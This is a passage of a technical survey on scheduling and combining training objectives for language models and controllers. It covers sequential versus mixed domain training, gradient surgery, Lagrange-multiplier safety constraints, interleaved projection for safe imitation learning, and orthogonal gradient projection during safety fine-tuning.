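The science test offers four choices per question, so 25.4% is about what guessing would score. Before training, the model scored about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Science training may therefore have taught it, in part, how to answer multiple-choice questions, and math training may have undone that. The experiments don't test this explanation.

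Yang and colleagues then added logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, and tried the three domains in every order.

| Schedule | Math | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, math, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Math, logic, science | 82.6% | 35.9% | 83.0% | 67.1% |
| Math, science, logic | 82.8% | 38.0% | 75.9% | 65.6% |
| Logic, science, math | 77.0% | 29.3% | 81.7% | 62.7% |
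| Science, logic, math | 78.0% | 30.4% | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| Science, math, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| Mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

The three sequential schedules that put math before science scored highest. Forgetting can't explain all of the differences, because the worst schedule ended with logic and still scored 24 points below the 88.1% that training on logic alone achieved in that domain. Earlier training on science and math had somehow made logic harder to learn, whereas sequential training usually favors the last objective.

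Mixed training had the best average here. It also had the best average when other kinds of puzzles replaced logic, but by only 0.6 points over the best sequential order. It was never the best for math. The logic scores are somewhat uncertain, because the logic-only run scored 97.7% in its training log but 88.1% in the final comparison.

### Math and chat, in sequence or in the same batch

Math and chat differ more than math and science do, because a program checks math answers while a reward model judges chat responses. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on both math and chat, with two passes over each domain's data. The overall average in the table also includes tests of instruction following and general knowledge. Chat scores can be negative because one of the chat tests compares answers with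 another model's.

| Model and schedule | Math | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, math then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat then math | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat then math | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |

For both models, mixed training scored higher overall than one order and lower than the other, but the better order was different for each model. Cai and colleagues recommend training on chat first, based on their analysis of Qwen, but in Llama this order erased almost all of the chat gains.

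The Qwen result is another case of an earlier domain limiting a later one. Qwen scored lower on chat when chat came last than when it came first. Cai and colleagues attribute this to entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. Math training lowered entropy, leaving the model with less variety to explore when chat training began. When chat came first, it raised entropy, which helped the later math phase.

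Merging worked badly in this setting. Averaging the weights of a math expert and a chat expert gave Qwen 59.6 on math but only 6.9 on chat. LongCat's merge combined only domains with fairly clear right answers, leaving chat and writing until later.

Cai and colleagues improved mixed training with gradient surgery, an existing technique that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If the math and chat gradients point in opposing directions, so that g_M · g_C is negative, the math gradient becomes

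g_M − (g_M · g_C / ‖g_C‖²) g_C

and the chat gradient changes in the same way. Their version does this separately for each part of the network, such as one layer's attention weights. Compared with plain mixing, it raised the overall score from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen and from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama. Applying surgery to the whole gradient at once already reached 44.2 and 30.1, so most of the gain came from the existing technique.

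### When easy objectives win

Mixing objectives doesn't guarantee a compromise either. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models to be accurate, concise and clear at the same time. They tried nine established ways of weighting the objectives, five that combine the rewards and four that combine the gradients. Even without alternation, training can favor some objectives at the expense of another.

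A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with fixed, equal weights peaked at 50% math accuracy and then fell to 36%, while its answers became shorter and clearer. Trained on accuracy alone, it ended at 54%. Lu and Jiang ran 30 such tests on three small models, using ten weighting methods, including one of their own. In 19 of the tests, accuracy fell substantially while another objective improved. Eighteen of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models, so the choice of model mattered more than the weighting method.

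They explain the effect by how the rewards vary among a model's answers to the same prompt. For a small step of size η,

change in objective m ≈ η × average Cov(r_m, s)

where r_m is the reward for objective m, s is the weighted total, and the covariance is positive if answers with a high total also tend to do well on objective m. Suppose a model gives either long, correct answers that score only on accuracy, or short, clear, wrong ones that score on the other two objectives. With equal weights, the wrong answers win by two points to one, so training makes them more common.

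The measurements only partly support this. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness declined, and its covariance was negative on 42% of prompts. But in the math runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang point out that their formula describes a single update, not the final result of training.

Their own method raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target, final accuracy rose from 36% to 44%. The covariance never reached that target, so the weight on accuracy grew at every step and ended at 74% of the total. The improvement may therefore come mostly from giving accuracy more weight.

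### What happens on a return visit

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, math, general questions and creative writing in turn, then briefly on math again. The math score was 66.5 after the first round of math training, 59.9 after general questions and 57.7 after creative writing. The second round of math training raised it to 66.0 and changed scores in the other three domains by less than a point.

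A short mixed phase on all four domains restored the math score only to 63.5, though it gave slightly better results on the other three domains than returning to math did. Returning to math averaged 66.4 and the mixed phase averaged 65.8, a difference too small to mean much when each figure comes from a single run.

The usual measures showed little sign of the damage to math. The gradients for math and general questions were almost perpendicular throughout joint training. Training on each domain noticeably changed few weights, and the neurons that changed most were largely different ones. But the model used many of the same neurons to answer math and general questions. Among the most active tenth of neurons in each layer, the overlap (the number shared divided by the number in either group) averaged 0.52. Between creative writing and the other domains, it was below 0.3. Training on general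 questions could therefore damage math through a few changes to neurons that the model also used for math.

Ding and colleagues tested this by undoing some of those changes without retraining. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot during training on general questions, and had moved in conflicting directions in the two domains. Restoring 1.3% recovered a fifth of the lost math performance, while restoring a random 1.3% made math slightly worse. Restoring a broader selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the score on general questions by only 0.13 points.

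They attribute the fast recovery to high curvature, which may also be why lost safety training returns quickly. After math training, the math loss was four to seven times as curved along the selected changes as along random ones. The explanation is incomplete because the theorem behind it assumes positive curvature and plain gradient descent, and the measured curvature in that direction had become negative by the end of training on general questions.

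Returning to an earlier task can also harm performance on others. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining on one problem raised the model's score on it from 11 to 16 out of 16, but cut its score on a related family of problems, which it had already mastered, from 64 to 23 out of 64. Ding and colleagues returned to math as a whole, which may be safer than retraining on a single problem.

Returning to math once isn't enough to reveal a limit cycle. To test whether the model was settling on a compromise, an experiment would have to repeat training on the other domains and check whether math performance fell by less the second time.

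### A different lead at every step

The method in *One Step, One Lead*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues, alternates between domains by giving a different one the lead at each step. It also corrects for the previous step, because consecutive updates can partly undo each other. The method improved on plain mixing.

The lead changes at every step, so the method is much closer to mixed training than to Nemotron-Cascade, whose stages last hundreds or thousands of steps. The method's success therefore isn't evidence that long alternating phases would work.

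## Task steps followed by blocks of safety correction

Someone training a controller for a race car may want the fastest one that keeps the car on the track. Safety is then a constraint, so the developer won't give up any of the required safety for speed, and safety beyond what is required has no value.

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026), each training cycle has one step of imitating an expert driver, followed by a block of k steps that pull the controller's actions towards the nearest safe ones. The safety phase is longer than the imitation phase and grows during training, whereas Lisa's alignment phases have a fixed length.

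### Staying inside the fence

The schedule imitates a standard method called projected gradient descent, which works like a hiker walking downhill in a fenced field with lower ground outside. Whenever a step takes the hiker over the fence, they return to the nearest point inside before taking the next one. They end up at the lowest point inside the field.

Suppose the expert steers at 1.2 at some point on the track, but anything above 1 takes the car off the road. The imitation loss is ½(v − 1.2)², where v is the controller's action. If each imitation step covers 10% of the distance to 1.2, v rises until it reaches 1. After that, every imitation step takes it to 1.02 and every projection returns it to 1. This small limit cycle is harmless if training always ends with a projection.

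Adding a weighted penalty to the imitation loss works less well. With a penalty of (λ/2)(v − 1)² for actions above 1, training settles at

v = 1 + 0.2/(1 + λ)

which is 1.018 for λ = 10 and stays above 1 for any finite λ. The penalty has no slope at the limit itself, so it can't hold the action there against the pull of the expert. Cao and Borrelli prove that the same bias arises whenever the best safe actions still differ from the expert's. Raising λ reduces the bias, but it also requires smaller steps.

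### Why the errors shrink

A neural network can't project its actions directly, because they all depend on the same weights. Even if the safe actions in every state form a simple convex set (one without dents or holes), the weights that produce them generally don't. Cao and Borrelli therefore approximate the projection with gradient steps on

safety loss = ½ × average of ‖action − nearest safe action‖²

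If each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the safe set, the distance shrinks geometrically, as it does within a phase of the one-weight problem:

distance after k steps ≤ ρᵏ × distance before, with ρ < 1

With ρ = 0.7, ten steps leave less than 3% of the distance. But the next imitation step can push the actions out again, so blocks of constant length may leave a small violation in every cycle. To remove it, k has to grow, though only like the logarithm of the number of cycles t:

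k = c ln(t + 2), rounded up

ρᵏ ≤ (t + 2)^(−c ln(1/ρ))

The right-hand side tends to zero as t grows. With c = 2 and ρ = 0.7, a block grows from 14 steps at the thousandth cycle to 28 at the millionth, and the share of the distance left after a block falls from 0.7% to 0.005%.

The program has to recompute the nearest safe actions at every step, because the network may not be able to reach the ones computed at the start of the block. Suppose a network can only give the same action v in two states, where the first state allows actions up to 1 and the second allows actions up to 3. If v starts at 2, the nearest safe actions are 1 and 2. With these targets fixed, training stops at 1.5, and the first state remains unsafe however long the block lasts. If the program recomputes the targets, the second state's target moves down with v, so v continues to 1.

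With recomputed targets, Cao and Borrelli prove that violations on the training states tend to zero under these assumptions:

- The dataset is fixed, and every state in it has a convex set of safe actions to which a program can find the exact nearest point.
- Each safety step moves the actions towards those points, with a sideways error smaller than a fraction κ_S < 1 of the intended movement.
- Each imitation step moves the actions towards the expert's, with a similar relative error of κ < 1.
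- The distance from the safe set after an imitation step stays bounded, and k grows without limit.

If κ + κ_S is also below 1, the final distance from the best safe actions is at most

(κ + κ_S)/(1 − κ − κ_S) × the expert's distance from the safe set

For κ = κ_S = 0.2, that is two thirds of the expert's distance. The theorem covers only the training states, so the car could still leave the track from a state outside that set.

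Results on a simpler control problem with a known solution mostly matched the theory. A network planned 20 moves ahead for an object that had to stay within set bounds, and the best unconstrained plan broke the constraints in about 70% of training states. After 1,200 to 3,800 gradient steps of interleaving, at most 1% of test episodes went out of bounds. After 4,000 steps with a weighted penalty, the share ranged from 49% at a penalty weight of λ = 10 to 1% at λ = 1,000. When the network chose one action at a time, only 1.5% of states needed correction. Each safety block then mostly affected states that needed no correction, and longer blocks stopped helping.

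### Results on the race track

In the main experiment, a simulated car drove around an L-shaped track. The expert was fast but left the permitted region in 26% of episodes. A separate program, the safety filter, tested 57 candidate actions around the controller's choice. It accepted an action only if the car could then brake and steer back to the center line without leaving the track. The filter supplied the training targets, but the finished controller drove without it.

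| Training method | Violating episodes | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the expert with the filter on | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Weighted penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Weighted penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Weighted penalty, weight 10, as many steps as interleaving | 5.7% | 5.192 s |
| Interleaving, one safety step | 11.7% | 5.142 s |
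| Interleaving, growing blocks, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaving, seven safety steps | 2.5% | 5.150 s |
| Interleaving, growing blocks, recomputed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The full method cut violations from 15.3% to 1.0% without slowing the car. Recomputing the targets mattered a lot, as the theory predicts. Growing the blocks mattered less, and Cao and Borrelli conclude that over 300 passes of training, the total amount of correction matters more than its growth.

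Interleaving still requires tuning a weight, which here sets the size of the safety steps. The table uses a weight of 10, and 100 did about as well. At weights of 1 or less, violations averaged 12.7%, and at 0.1 interleaving was worse than the penalty. Interleaving also used plain gradient descent for the safety loss, while the penalty used Adam, which may account for some of the gap.

Cao and Borrelli point out that the theorem doesn't explain the improvement. The filter corrected only 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety blocks, and 88% to 95% of each block's effect (measured by squared change in the actions) fell on states that were already safe. This puts κ_S at about 0.94 or more. Even in the best case, the theorem guarantees only that eight steps remove 39% of the distance to the safe set.

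The gain came through the data instead. Cao and Borrelli used DAgger, a method in which the learner does more and more of the driving while the expert labels the states it reaches. Safety steps early in training changed where the learner drove, and therefore which examples it collected. New controllers trained by plain imitation had violations in 3.6% of episodes when trained on data from an interleaved run, compared with 30.6% when trained on data from a plain imitation run. Cao and Borrelli didn't repeat this test with data from the penalty runs. This benefit would be absent with a fixed dataset, such as the ones most developers use for supervised fine-tuning.

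The method takes more computation because up to eight safety steps follow each imitation step, and the filter runs a new search for each safety step. The finished controller takes little computation to run because it doesn't need the filter, although Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping one as a fallback.

### A price on violations

Projection needs a program that can find the nearest safe action. An unsafe paragraph has no obvious nearest safe paragraph, so language model developers have mostly enforced constraints with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the model violates the constraint and falls while it complies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations.

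Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score its cost, meaning how harmful it is. The language model then maximized

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

and after each update the program adjusted the multiplier λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ × (average cost − limit)

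Here α is the multiplier's learning rate, and working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B model to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because Dai and colleagues also collected new preference data in each round and added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model.

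A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred answers from the model trained with the multiplier.

The constraint covers only the average cost, so very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) comes closer to that goal, in supervised fine-tuning, by giving each training example its own multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models and adds a probabilistic guarantee of harmlessness.

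### Why multipliers oscillate

The multiplier λ adds up past violations, so it reacts late. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost below the limit. λ falls until the cost rises back to the limit, and by then λ is too low to stop the cost from exceeding it.

One weight x is enough to derive this. Suppose the task loss is (a/2)x², the constraint requires x to equal d, and both x and λ change continuously:

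dx/dt = −ax − λ

dλ/dt = α(x − d)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + a·dx/dt + α(x − d) = 0

This is the equation of a spring with stiffness α and friction a. The weight oscillates if a² < 4α. With a = 0.2 and α = 1, each full oscillation is about half as large as the one before. Without friction, the oscillation never dies out, as in the xy game.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used a general version of this equation, which they credit to Platt and Barr (1988), to design a remedy. Engineers would call the ordinary multiplier an integral controller, because it responds only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising:

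λ = K_P × violation + K_I × sum of past violations + K_D × latest rise in cost

with λ set to zero if the result is negative. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β changes the friction from a to a + β. In the example, β = 1.8 is just enough to stop the oscillation.

In tests on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the cost overshot or oscillated in most of the environments with an ordinary multiplier. Raising the multiplier's learning rate eventually removed the swings in cost, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The proportional term damped the swings over a wide range of learning rates while rewards stayed high. Adding the derivative term also prevented the initial overshoot.

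Instability remains a problem in newer work. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the instability gets worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each situation. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trace part of the instability to abrupt jumps in the multiplier, λ. For a fixed policy, the exact best value of λ is zero if the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed if it is above, so a tiny change in cost can flip λ from one to the other. They replace this jump with a gradual increase that can begin before the average cost reaches the limit. In six of 18 settings on a benchmark of visual tasks, their agent earned more reward than the human baseline while meeting the cost limit.

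Multipliers did not help much on the race track. Cao and Borrelli tried two versions, with final weights of about 4.4 and 19. The first violated the constraint in 15.6% of episodes and the second in 12.8%, and both were slower than interleaving.

### Multipliers in language models

For a language model, the swing matters because a developer normally releases the final weights, while the standard guarantee for multiplier methods covers only an average over training. Developers can average weights, as Kim and colleagues did during fine-tuning, although *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this isn't possible for a large model. But the guarantee doesn't extend to such an average in a deep network.

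The paper's alternative is a fixed penalty proportional to the violation, which applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. Unlike a squared penalty, its slope does not shrink to zero as the cost comes down to the limit. In the steering example, any weight above 0.2 would make v = 1 the exact optimum, but with steps of ordinary size, v would keep moving back and forth around it.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, keep the multiplier but change its update. If g_t is the multiplier's gradient at step t, their method uses

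2g_t − g_{t−1}

which equals g_t plus its latest change. Summed over many steps, those changes add up to the current gradient, so the correction acts like a proportional term. They prove that their full method, which also looks ahead when updating the model, converges to the solution if it can choose the probability of every answer freely. For a real network, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the solution.

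Their simplest test has two possible answers. One earns more reward but is unsafe, and the constraint limits its probability to 30%. The standard method kept oscillating, while theirs settled at the optimum. They then trained Alpaca-7B with deliberately large steps, using about five times the model learning rate in *Safe RLHF* and 12 to 50 times its multiplier learning rate. Their method met the safety constraint, while the standard one ended with worse safety. This shows that the correction helps when training is unstable, but it doesn't show whether developers need it at ordinary learning rates.

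Published runs provide little evidence about whether repeated oscillations occur. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the cost was too high and then fell, as intended. But the run started from a trained model and lasted only 20 steps, which may be too short for repeated oscillations to appear.

### Safety steps that spare general ability

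A developer can also reverse the roles, making safety the objective and existing abilities the constraint. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment), which projects the gradient instead of the actions.

Every few steps, it computes the model's gradients on small sets of general examples, such as one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It turns these into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, and removes them from the safety gradient g:

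g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …

For a small enough step, the part of the safety gradient that remains has almost no effect on the general losses. Unlike the gradient surgery that Cai and colleagues used, OGPSA changes the safety gradient even when it aligns with the general gradients, so it also discards any part of a safety step that would have improved general ability.

Sun and colleagues applied OGPSA to SFT followed by DPO on 10,000 safety examples. The table compares this method with the same training without OGPSA, and with training that adds 10,000 general examples. StrongReject tests safety, SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following.

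| Model and training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT then DPO | 95.5 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with general data | 73.2 | 3.5 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with OGPSA | 97.1 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 56.6 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT then DPO | 99.9 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
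| Llama-3.1-8B, with general data | 75.7 | 4.1 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with OGPSA | 94.5 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

OGPSA restored nearly all of Qwen's lost instruction following and more than half of Llama's, with little loss in this safety score. On WildChat, another safety test, Llama's score fell from 59.4 to 45.8.

The paper's headline figure is an average gain over the original model on ten benchmarks, which rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. These averages are misleading because they average relative changes, so a benchmark with a very low starting score has a huge influence. Qwen's SimpleQA score rose from 0.5 to 3.0, which alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement. The instruction-following scores are better evidence that the method works.

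The general gradients become outdated as the weights change, like the fixed targets in racing. In a test with DPO on Qwen, computing them only once gave a SimpleQA score of 1.5, about the same as without OGPSA, while refreshing them every five steps raised it to 3.4. Refreshing every two steps gave the best StrongReject score but lowered instruction following from 63.4 to 59.9. Even a fresh projection cancels only the immediate effect of a step. Curvature can still steer training towards damage, as in Springer and colleagues' two-weight example.

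OGPSA also mainly protects the abilities the developer chooses to measure. With only helpfulness examples, the SimpleQA score was just 1.9. A hundred or two hundred examples per ability were enough, but the extra gradients lengthened SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. SFT with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.
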